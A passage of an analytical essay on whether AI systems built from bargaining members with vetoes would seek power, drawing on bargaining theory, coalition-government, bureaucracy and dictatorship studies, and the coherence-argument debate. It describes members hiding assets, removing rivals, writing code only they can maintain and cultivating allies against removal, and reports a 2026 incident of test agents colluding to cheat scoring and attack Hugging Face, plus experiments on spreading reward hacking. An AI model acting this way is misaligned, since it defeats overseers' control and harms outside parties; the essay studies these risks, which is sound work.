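Owning a server may not help a member bargain, even though the member doesn't need to make a threat it would regret carrying out. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) mentions a principle from the economists Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that an option a bargainer wouldn't really take has no effect on the bargain. Suppose member 1 has bought a server for 15 units and can use it only by walking out for good. It won't give up half of the remaining 85 units for something worth 20, so member 2 can ignore the server. Each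 then gets 42.5, and member 1 has lost 7.5 units by buying it. On this principle, member 1 would gain from buying the server only if it were worth more than 50 units. A member would then have no use for small assets, but might still want one large enough to make it independent.

Small assets are useful if they pay out during a stalemate. In the 2007 model, two bargainers collect payoffs in every period until they agree, so what each earns while waiting affects the final division. A server that keeps running member 1's project while the rest of the agent is deadlocked would strengthen member 1's bargaining position.

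Allies can have the same effect, as they did for the loyal member that could warn humans. Other members could also look for supporters. For example, a member that wrote popular songs might cultivate listeners who would complain if anyone removed it.

### Acting without the others' consent

Under a full unanimity rule, member 2 would veto buying the first server, because its share would fall from 50 to 32.5. Member 1 couldn't compensate it, because the purchase shrinks the total from 100 to 85, and no division of 85 leaves both members at least as well off as before. A veto is more effective here than against shared growth, which produces a gain the members can divide.

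The argument therefore applies only if members can act without the others' consent. They might be able to if tasks are delegated. For example, a committee that had to approve every small payment would get little done, so a designer might let each member spend up to some limit. Ngo suggested that members who don't trust one another could each take sole charge of one type of decision. They would then not have to trust a merged agent, but the member in charge of buying computers could choose ones that only it could use.

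Members might also have unintended private channels for acting in the world, which a veto over the agent's official decisions can't block. Wentworth and Lorell listed this as an open problem with their shutdown design. They didn't know how to make sure that the members would negotiate over the agent's actions instead of breaking out and acting on their own.

Another problem with buying an asset secretly is that the member has to reveal it to benefit from it. Van Damme and Lang studied bargainers who know everything about each other except how good each other's fallbacks are, and who both know that some agreement would be better than none. Their result applies when the bargainers can trade utility at a constant rate, as the two members can by passing units to each other, and when every combination of fallbacks is possible. Under those conditions, no procedure that always reaches an efficient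 agreement can make anyone's expected share depend on their fallback. If claiming a good fallback earned a larger share, bargainers with poor fallbacks would claim one too.

In one example, two people must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. Neither knows how much the other would mind failing to agree. If both are known to prefer a fair coin toss to no agreement, the coin toss is the only symmetric procedure that always reaches one.

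A hidden server is therefore worth having only if the members use a procedure that sometimes fails, or if its owner can prove it exists. Member 1 would do best to hide the purchase until it is complete and then show member 2 the server. This might be easy for software members if they can inspect each other's assets on request but don't see every transaction.

### Leverage without assets

A member can also strengthen its position by changing how it bargains. Wentworth and Lorell wanted the task member to have most of the bargaining power in their design. A commenter objected that any member with a veto could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything else. The shutdown member could then insist on half, whatever the designer intended. The commenter considered making some members' vetoes fail at random, but thought this would break the design. Another idea was to give the members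 fixed beliefs about how the others would respond, so that they would expect to gain nothing from hard bargaining. But these beliefs could be wrong about other agents the members have to deal with.

A member can demand more than an equal share. If member 1 binds itself to accept nothing below 90 of the 100 units, member 2 can take 10 or get nothing. Each member therefore has reason to bind itself before the other does. In this commitment race, both may bind themselves to demands that can't be met together, and then they never agree.

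Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model suggests a limit to what stubbornness can achieve. Each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. Ordinary bargainers imitate such types, and each then waits for the other to give in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each bargainer can secure almost exactly its share in Nash's threat game by demanding that share and refusing anything less. This share depends on the fallbacks, so a stubborn member still has reason to buy a server. The model assumes that the bargainers are equally patient, can sign binding contracts and announce their positions at the same time, so it doesn't cover a member that can commit itself before the other speaks.

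Members might also change what they want, as in Ngo's example of an AI that makes itself furious when it gets no cake. Another commenter suggested basing the bargain on each AI's original goals, which the other side might infer from records of its training. Ngo doubted that this would work between equally intelligent agents, because as one puts more intelligence into detecting deception, the other puts more into deceiving.

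This kind of distortion could make an agent bolder. Suppose the two members divide 100 units, have no fallbacks, and are both cautious, so that each member's utility is the square root of its units. Nash bargaining gives them 50 each. If member 1 alters itself so that its utility equals its number of units, the product of their utilities becomes s₁ × √s₂, which is largest when member 1 gets 66.7 units and member 2 gets 33.3. Member 2 can get back to 50 by altering itself in the same way, but then neither member is cautious any more. Both would now accept the earlier gamble with a 60 percent chance of doubling the agent's resources, which they would have refused when they were cautious.

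The voting system can also reward exaggeration. Ngo considered random-ballot voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Members with different favorites can gain by agreeing to vote for a compromise, but he noted that this gives each member a reason to start from an extreme position and demand concessions for moving away from it.

For example, suppose that member 1 wants the agent to build 40 data centers and member 2 wants 20, and that each member's loss is the square of the distance from its favorite number. If both vote honestly, the result is a coin toss between 40 and 20. Member 2's expected loss from the toss is 200, so it won't agree to 40, which would give it a loss of 400. But if member 1 commits to voting for 100, member 2's expected loss from the toss rises to 3,200, and it will settle for 40. Member 2 can respond by committing to vote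 for none. If they then fail to agree, the agent builds a number of data centers that neither member wanted, either 100 or none.

A member gains most by destroying its rival and so escaping the veto, as in Wentworth and Lorell's design. One commenter thought the balance between their two members might also fail if one became much smarter. In the server example, member 1 would have the whole stock to itself if member 2 were gone, so it would spend up to 50 units of the stock on a sure way to remove member 2. It gains only 2.5 units by buying a server.

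### Rival divisions in a firm

Economists have modeled similar rivalries between the divisions of a company. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, study how internal power struggles affect how a diversified firm allocates its resources. In their model, headquarters has limited power over two divisions, and each division can choose an investment that helps the whole firm or one that mainly helps itself. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, illustrates this with Gucci's handbags and perfumes. Both lines profit if both protect the brand, but either could raise its own profits by letting the brand's quality decline.

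Managers are more likely to choose the selfish investment when the divisions differ greatly in resources or opportunities. Headquarters can persuade them to cooperate by moving funds from the division with better opportunities to the one with worse. The model predicts that funds will move towards the better opportunities if the divisions are similar, but may go to the least efficient division as the divisions become more different. A composite agent with very unequal members might likewise have to spend resources badly to keep them working together.

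Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* includes a version of the outside asset. Division managers split a fixed amount of time between productive work and improving their bargaining position with the chief executive. They can raise their value to other employers by attending conferences and giving speeches ("résumé-polishing"). In another version of the model, called scorched earth, managers make themselves hard to replace, for example by keeping accounts that nobody else can follow. Managers of weak divisions do more of this because they lose less output for each hour away from productive work. The chief executive appeases them with larger investment budgets, since cash payments would cost the executive more personally.

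If members of an AI behaved similarly, those that contributed least to the joint work would spend the most effort on leverage. A member could practice scorched earth by writing code that only it can maintain, without owning anything outside the agent. Résumé-polishing is less likely, because a member that can't run without the rest of the agent can't leave for another job as a manager can.

### More assets, less power

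Rivalry can give an agent more assets and still leave it weaker. When both members buy servers, their joint stock falls from 100 units to 70. If each server is also worth r units to the agent after the members agree, they then have 70 + 2r units between them, which is more than 100 only if r is above 15. But at that value a server is worth more than it costs, so a single maximizer would have bought the servers too. The purchases that happen only because of rivalry therefore make the agent poorer.

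Rivalry can also break up the agent. With five members, after two have bought servers, the buyers get 26 units each and the others get 6. A third member can raise its fallback to 20 by buying a server too. That leaves a stock of 55, but the three owners will accept an agreement only if it gives them at least 60 in total. The talks fail, the owners keep their servers, worth 60 in total, and nobody can use the remaining stock.

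How much the members waste depends on how strongly the division responds to their fallbacks. If they always split the remaining stock equally, buying a server would give member 1 42.5 instead of 50, so it wouldn't buy one. A less drastic change would also work. Suppose the rule multiplies the difference between the fallbacks by k:

S/2 + k(d₁ − d₂)/2.

Buying a server then changes member 1's share by 10k − 7.5, so member 1 gains only if k is above 0.75. But no such rule can keep a member that would get more by leaving.

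In their model of guns and land, Anbarci and colleagues compared the equal-gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules with an equal-sacrifice rule. Under equal sacrifice, both sides give up the same amount from the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than its fallback. When the two sides are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice, second best under Kalai–Smorodinsky and worst under equal gains, because guns affect the division most under equal gains. This ranking may not hold if the sides are very different or the contested land is unimportant. In the server example, all three rules give the same split, because the members can exchange units one for one.

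Designers face a tradeoff with equal gains, the rule under which no member had reason to veto growth, because it can also encourage members to spend more on threats. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to rivals who can also trade, and finds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are large enough, at least one of the other rules allows both sides to stay unarmed.

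Rivalry could still make an agent more dangerous if a member can acquire an asset while using little of the joint stock. A member might persuade somebody to lend it computing power, or steal some, without reducing what the others have. A single maximizer would also have reason to take useful computing power, but in a divided agent a rival may act alone, so a member that objects to theft may never get the chance to veto it. The rival may also take something that would be useless to the agent as a whole, much as Powell's faction goes to war to stay in power.

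The effect on people outside also depends on who controls the assets. The five-member agent lost 40 of its 100 units when it broke up, and probably became less able to carry out any large plan. But anyone trying to shut it down would have to find three servers with three different owners.

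## What do governments, bureaucracies, firms and groups of AI agents show?

Governments, bureaucracies and firms have members with their own goals, and social scientists have measured what many of them do with money and weapons. Researchers have also started to study large groups of AI agents. Few of these studies are about power-seeking itself, and public spending and military disputes are only rough signs of it.

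### Why coalitions spend more

When several parties govern a country together, the government is a composite agent and the parties are its members. Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006) argue in *Short versus Long Coalitions* that a coalition government will spend more than a single party representing the same voters, because each party in the coalition ignores the costs that fall on the other parties' supporters.

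In a hypothetical example, five equal groups each want one project, such as farm subsidies. A project of size x is worth x to the group that wants it and costs x², which all five groups share equally. Each group pays only a fifth of the cost of its own project, so it wants the size that maximizes x − x²/5, which is 2.5.

Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 are in government. If one party represents all three, it counts three fifths of every project's cost and chooses a size of 0.83. If each group has its own party, which controls that group's project, all three parties choose 2.5. In the table, a group's net gain is the value of its project minus its share of the total cost.

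| Parties in government | Project sizes | Total cost | Net gain, groups 1 and 2 | Net gain, group 3 | Net gain, groups 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for all three groups | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 2.1 | 0.42 each | 0.42 | −0.42 each |
| Two, one for groups 1 and 2 and one for group 3 | 1.25, 1.25, 2.5 | 9.4 | −0.63 each | 0.63 | −1.88 each |
| Three, one for each group | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | **18.8** | **−1.25 each** | **−1.25** | −3.75 each |

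With three parties, the government spends nine times as much as with one, and even the groups in power end up worse off than if nobody had built anything. Each party would veto this result if it could vote on the projects as a package. They overspend because each party decides alone on its own project, as ministers may do in their departments. Members of a composite agent could overspend in the same way if each controlled part of the budget.

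Bawn and Rosenbluth tested the prediction on 17 European countries from 1970 to 1998. Public spending was higher by nearly half a percentage point of GDP for each additional party in government. The estimate controls for economic conditions and lasting differences between countries. It also controls for the previous year's spending, so the effect could build up while a coalition stays in office. The number of parties in parliament made little difference unless it changed the number in government.

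The number of ministers may matter more than the number of parties. Kontopoulos and Perotti had argued that spending is high when individual policymakers don't bear its full cost. *Fragmented Fiscal Policy* (Perotti and Kontopoulos, 2002) studied 19 mostly wealthy countries from 1970 to 1995 and found that cabinet size affected government budgets more than coalition size did. *Do Large Cabinets Favor Large Governments?* (2022) similarly found that Swiss cantons with larger cabinets spent more and collected more revenue from 1980 to 1998. The effect was smaller under rules requiring a balanced budget, which limit total spending even though no single minister has reason to limit it.

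It's less clear that these governments became more powerful. Perotti and Kontopoulos found that cabinets and coalitions had the most effect on transfers, such as pensions and benefits. A government that pays larger pensions briefly controls more money, but it may not be able to do more than before. The link with borrowing is also weak. *Presidentialism, Electoral Identifiability, and Budget Balances in Democratic Systems* (Cheibub, 2006) studied democracies in 98 countries between 1970 and 2002 and found that coalition government made no difference to the budget balance. That doesn't contradict the other studies, because a coalition can raise taxes and spending together.

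### Trading support for an empire

The political scientist Jack Snyder described a similar process in foreign policy. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he examines Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and asks why great powers keep expanding after it stops benefiting them. The losses eventually outweigh the gains because other states join forces against the expanding one, the most valuable territory has already been taken, and a larger territory costs more to run.

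According to Wikisum's *Snyder*, an unsigned student summary of the book, Snyder argues that narrow interest groups gain power by trading support for each other's projects. The coalition ends up backing expansion that may be nobody's first choice. In Germany before the First World War, for example, heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Each group got its project, and together the projects made Germany more enemies than any of the groups had wanted.

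The bargain alone doesn't explain why the groups accept this. If each group could veto the whole package and judged its effects correctly, none would accept one that left it worse off than the default. Snyder argues that the coalition justifies its policies with myths, and that its own leaders come to believe them. The myths are that a single loss will set off many others, that whoever attacks first has a large advantage, and that enemies will give in when threatened. The groups also shift part of the burden to people outside the coalition, as the governing parties did with groups 4 and 5.

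Snyder expected such overexpansion less often in democracies, where power is spread among more interests. His theory can explain why states in similar positions behave differently. Five case studies can't show how often such coalitions overexpand, but they do count against the idea that coalition-builders are generally peaceful, since these coalitions held together by expanding. The unsigned summary also includes doubts about Snyder's claim that states overexpand more often than they expand too little, and a call to test it.

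### Vetoes slow change in both directions

If every party in a coalition can veto a change to the budget, the coalition should find it hard to raise spending and just as hard to cut it. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this idea in his theory of veto players, the people or parties whose agreement a government needs to change a policy. Policy should change less, in any direction, when there are more veto players and their views are further apart.

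*Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions* (Blais, Kim and Foucault, 2010) reviews research on coalitions and veto players. Tsebelis found that Western European governments passed fewer important laws when their coalition partners were further apart ideologically. He and Eric Chang also found that such governments changed the makeup of their budgets less from year to year. In a study of 18 advanced countries, Eunyoung Ha found that veto players offset much of the upward pressure that globalization put on welfare spending.

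Blais and colleagues then tested the idea on total spending, excluding military spending and interest payments, using 544 yearly observations from 32 parliamentary democracies between 1972 and 2000. They reasoned that a government with a deficit is under pressure to cut spending, and one with a surplus is tempted to spend more. The table uses their estimates to show how much more or less, in percentage points of GDP, governments would spend the year after a deficit or surplus of 5 percent of GDP than the year after a balanced budget.

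| Parties in government | After a deficit | After a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Two | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Three | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Four | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A single-party government cuts spending after a deficit and raises it after a surplus, while a coalition of four parties hardly reacts to either. This also helps explain why other researchers found that coalitions spend more, since coalitions may often have looked like big spenders because they failed to cut. By these estimates, an extra party is associated with higher spending when the previous year's deficit was above 1.4 percent of GDP, and with lower spending otherwise. There were deficits in 64 percent of the cases here and, according to Blais and colleagues, in 70 percent of those in Bawn and Rosenbluth's study.

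This probably isn't the whole explanation. At the average deficit in the sample, about 3 percent of GDP, an extra party adds only about 0.1 percentage points, much less than Bawn and Rosenbluth's half a point. Coalitions may well have both problems, with ministers who can add to their own budgets and partners who can block cuts.

The results suggest that vetoes would make a composite AI slower to acquire resources and also slower to give them up. Tsebelis concluded that a government can't cope with a sudden shock if it has many veto players whose preferences are far apart. An AI built that way might also be slow to change course after people discovered that it was doing something dangerous.

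### Bureaus and company divisions

Governments also have to bargain with their own departments. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that the heads of government bureaus try to maximize their budgets, because a larger budget brings them staff, status and influence. The legislature can refuse a request, but it knows less than the bureau about what the work costs and has no other supplier.

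Suppose Q units of a service are worth 10Q − Q²/2 to the legislature, and each unit costs 6. The legislature would do best with 4 units, which are worth 32 and cost 24. But if the bureau can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for a budget of 48 to supply 8 units. These are worth 48, so the legislature is no worse off than with no service. It would accept a slightly smaller request, because that would leave it better off. In Niskanen's basic model, the bureau produces twice the amount that is best for the legislature, unless the legislature runs out of uses for the service first.

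The legislature can veto any proposal, but the veto only protects it from outcomes worse than the default. A member that writes the proposals can therefore make a composite agent grow well beyond what the other members would have chosen, as long as they prefer that growth to the default. The other members could limit this by making counteroffers or by finding out what the work really costs.

Niskanen's critics questioned whether officials want large budgets. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that managers care about the part of the budget they can spend freely, not its total size. A bureau might then charge too much for a modest amount of work. Niskanen later accepted much of this criticism. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often gain little from a bigger budget and would rather run a small unit close to the center of power,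 so they may hand routine work to other agencies. How much a member wants resources therefore depends on what it can do with them. The legislature's bargaining position also depends on whether it can compare the bureau with another supplier.

The evidence from firms is mostly about how they divide their investment. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales modeled rival divisions choosing between joint and selfish projects, and tested the model on diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993. As the model predicted, firms with more unequal divisions put more of their money into divisions with poor opportunities. In a 1997 study, the economist Owen Lamont found that when the price of oil collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their other businesses too, mostly in units that the rest of the company had been subsidizing.

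In 2001 the economist Toni Whited argued that the apparent misallocation in such studies may come from errors in measuring each division's opportunities. Even if the misallocation is real, it shows that rivalry affects where a firm invests, but not whether diversified firms acquire more in total than single-business firms.

### Dictators and the colleagues who can restrain them

Military conflict is closer to what people fear from a power-seeking AI. Some dictators rule largely alone, while others need the support of colleagues who could remove them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks (2012) compared how often these kinds of dictatorship started military disputes. She expected a leader to be more careful about using force if colleagues could punish mistakes. She expected military officers to restrain a leader less than civilians would, because officers' training makes them more likely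 to see threats and to think that force works.

She argues that personal rule by an officer is the most warlike, followed by personal rule by a civilian, a junta of officers, and a civilian party, though she expects little difference between the first two. If this is right, colleagues who hold something like a veto do restrain a leader, but how much depends on whether they are officers or civilians.

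Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suspected that the difference between juntas and party regimes came from their disputes with neighboring countries. A country in a long dispute over territory builds a large army, which can then take over the government. The dispute also makes conflict more likely, whoever governs. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals, depending on how he measured rivalry.

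He then examined which states started disputes between 1946 and 2000, using about 850,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries. The table converts his estimates into odds relative to a democracy's, so a figure of 2 means twice the odds of starting a dispute in a given year. The last column also allows for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as a history of hostility not captured by the other measures.

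| Type of rule | Without territorial rivalries | Allowing for territorial rivalries | Also allowing for differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian party | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Personal rule by an officer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Personal rule by a civilian | **2.5** | **2.7** | **3.4** |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first column of Kim's results, juntas start more disputes than party regimes, and the difference is statistically significant. It is no longer significant once he allows for territorial rivalries. In the last column, party regimes start more disputes than juntas, but that difference isn't significant either. When Kim instead counts the state that wanted to change the status quo as the one that started the dispute, and allows for differences between pairs of states, party regimes start significantly more disputes than juntas.

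Kim also separated territorial disputes from other disputes. Juntas started more territorial disputes than party regimes did, but not more of the other kind. This is consistent with their borders being the cause, because if officers were simply more aggressive, they should have started more disputes of both kinds.

Civilians who rule alone have the highest odds in every column, though Kim found that they stood out only in disputes that weren't about territory. In the last column, their odds of starting a dispute are about twice those of party regimes. This is some evidence that colleagues restrain leaders. But Weeks suggests that violent and ambitious people are more likely to end up ruling alone, so the leader's character could explain both the lack of colleagues and the conflicts. Officers who rule alone also have similar odds to juntas in the second column, so colleagues seem to make less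 difference when everyone involved is a soldier.

### How unlike an AI are these institutions?

People in government share a biology. They get tired and grow old, and they usually don't want to be killed, which gives even bitter rivals some reason to avoid a ruinous war. The agents that make up a composite AI might not share that fear. They might also be much more alike than the members of any cabinet, because a developer can run many copies of the same model.

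Politicians and officials also work under laws. A court can enforce a balanced-budget rule or a contract, and voters can remove a coalition that spends too much. Members of an AI would need some other way to enforce their agreements, such as reading each other's code.

People can usually leave, too. A party can quit its coalition and a minister can resign, while a member of a composite AI may be unable to run anywhere else. Research on dictators suggests that this could make disputes more bitter. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued that rulers who expect prison or death after losing power are less willing to make concessions to other states. A member that expected the others to delete it might be equally unwilling to compromise. But Debs and Goemans thought that monarchs faced the same danger, and monarchies started the fewest disputes in Kim's data. Kim suggests that this may be because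 royal families share power through councils.

States also face other states of similar strength. These rivals give them a reason to arm, as in the territorial disputes Kim studied, but also punish them for expanding too far, as in Snyder's cases. An AI much stronger than everyone around it would face neither the threat nor the punishment. Finally, coalition partners choose each other, and those who can't agree tend to break up and drop out of the data. The studies therefore mostly cover partners who were compatible enough to govern together.

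### When AI agents form groups

Groups of AI agents avoid some of these problems, although the best-documented case was an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 of their messages and files for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

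OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack was mainly a search for information about how scoring worked. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but they thought the results would help everyone and were generally inclined to help their peers.

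The group acquired resources useful for almost any task, including shared tools and access to computer systems. Some of its projects required more than one agent. To get information for the others, some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Members with separate goals would have had less reason to make such sacrifices, and members with vetoes could have refused.

These agents were a composite agent only in a loose sense, and their goals were very similar. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that a single internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, with a second model accounting for only about 5 percent of the activity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents were unlikely to find the group unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The high participation rate may therefore reflect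 which agents joined the group as much as the group's effect on them.

The group also had no unanimity rule. METR found that the agents used words like "veto" and "stop" to manage their shared tools, but the attack did not require every agent's consent. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but this did not stop the others. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that another agent had blocked a plan to trick people, although it had helped start the attack. That agent objected to one method but accepted the goal, much as a member of a group might veto theft but not growth.

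A real unanimity rule might have made a large difference. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be less than one in a thousand. But copies of one model that read the same messages don't decide independently, so the chance that all agree could be far higher.

Experiments give a better idea of how strongly agents influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault or submit an honest solution that failed, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

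When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

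This matters for any committee of AI agents with vetoes. Suppose a committee cheats only if all five of its agents are willing, and each agent decides independently. If the agents have seen only honest work and each has a 4 percent chance of being willing, all five would be willing about one time in ten million. If one bad precedent raises each agent's chance to 94 percent, all five would be willing 73 percent of the time, and the vetoes would offer little protection.

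Rejecting a cheat didn't undo its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer, which acted much like a member with a veto, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early on. When one teammate's cheat was on record without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

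Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater and silent honest agents, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. With warnings, it reached only 12 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the cheating didn't always persist. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking power, and Vaid's agents had no vetoes over one another. But the experiments show how a member's willingness to object can change, which formal models of vetoes usually hold fixed.

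### Do members' goals matter more than their number?

A veto can stop expansion only if someone who holds it wants to stop it. Blais and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Bawn showed that Germany's Free Democrats, a small party that often governed with a larger one, were able to veto spending increases in areas favored by their partners on the left or the right. Bawn and Rosenbluth acknowledge that their model leaves out parties that mainly want a small state. One such party could do more to hold down spending than several others that each want a project.

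Vaid's results support the same conclusion. When the record was empty, team size made almost no difference. None of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. What the agents had seen and which model they used both made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, whereas every OpenAI model in the experiments cheated more after seeing one.

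The evidence from governments is more mixed. Blais and colleagues measured the ideological distance between the two parties furthest apart in each coalition, on a ten-point scale. Coalitions with no distance between their parties responded to deficits and surpluses about as strongly as single-party governments did, while those with a distance of about three points hardly responded. Having more parties had a similar effect, but the study tested the two factors separately, so the results don't show which matters more.

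In other studies, goals mattered less. In the Swiss cantons, cabinet size mattered and ideology was largely unimportant. Perotti and Kontopoulos also found that ideology mattered less than cabinet size. In both cases, though, cabinet size is the number of ministers, who may be able to add to their own budgets without being able to block anyone else's. More ministers with that power would be expected to raise spending even if none of them had unusual goals.

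Kim's results remove most of the support that Weeks's comparison of officers and civilians gave to the claim that veto-holders' goals matter. That comparison would have been the clearest evidence, since both groups can restrain a leader. The studies therefore support the claim mainly where members can block a decision, as the Free Democrats could.

This makes it important for a designer to choose members that will object when it matters, but it may be hard to predict which ones will. Vaid notes that in another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

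## Does the case for AI risk need coherent agents?

Coalition governments and teams of AI agents can gather money or computer access without having one consistent goal. But according to an influential argument, any sufficiently capable AI will eventually act as if it had one. In this debate, an agent is coherent if its choices could come from maximizing the expected value of a single utility function.

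### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap. After three swaps, the agent has its original apple back and is three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the coherence argument, every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can suffer some loss of this kind. Capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will act as if they maximize expected utility. Most utility functions favor gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, so capable agents will probably do both.

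The argument is attractive because it seems to require no knowledge of what an AI wants. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains why capable agents might avoid losing money to traders, although he rejects the argument. Engineers will work hard to make AI systems competent, companies will keep the best systems and drop the rest, and AI will probably help to improve its successors. If such losses are a kind of incompetence, this work should reduce them.

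If the argument is sound, a committee whose members have vetoes is at best a stage on the way to a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell reached this conclusion by considering the contracts that the members could sign.

### What do the theorems prove?

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" support the case for AI risk. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that no theorem shows that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, shows that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but only for agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability, and they don't constrain preferences.

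The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the confusion to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility maximization from avoiding losses and overlooked the completeness assumption.

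A commenter thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict, because any plain English summary leaves out some assumptions. The commenter also proved a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. If no series of switches can return the agent to where it started with less money, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley answered that this falls far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Pricing every switch also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged. They agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, since somebody also has to explain why an AI would pursue goals at all.

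Wentworth's pizza committee violates the completeness axiom, so the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes a money-pump argument for completeness. As with the pizza trades, an agent can avoid being pumped by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

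### Is it worth avoiding every loss?

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict what AI will do. He starts his criticism with continuity instead. Suppose an agent prefers a good outcome to a middling one and a middling one to a disaster, but won't accept any risk of disaster for a chance of the good outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a billion. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent reduces its risk of disaster.

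Some researchers would deliberately build AI that violates a coherence axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends lexicographic utilities, which violate the continuity axiom by giving one goal absolute priority over another.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every guaranteed loss. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

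A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences and can supply the goods. People usually take advantage of each other through fraud, force or better information, none of which requires the victim to be incoherent. Making an AI coherent also takes effort that engineers could spend on teaching it about financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes an impossible amount of computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An agent with cyclic preferences might not even want a coherent successor. If it prefers a carrot to an apple, it gains nothing from a successor that has the opposite preference and pays to swap carrots for apples.

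Even if we proved that AI will maximize expected utility, we could predict very little from that alone, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Someone who buys bananas at noon, carrots at one and apples at two might simply prefer each food at that hour. To predict power-seeking, we also need to know roughly what the utility function is about, which the argument from coherence was supposed to make unnecessary.

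Defenders of coherence arguments also make a weaker claim. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, but may not do so. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that there is a force towards pursuing goals. Bales accepts something close to this, and expects the pressure to be strongest in situations an AI often meets, especially where somebody is likely to exploit it.

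This version seems right, but it allows an AI to stay divided wherever the division does it little harm. Training may be a more direct source of goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly, because it scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. But Turner has warned that a trained agent may not aim at the reward.

### How coherent are current models?

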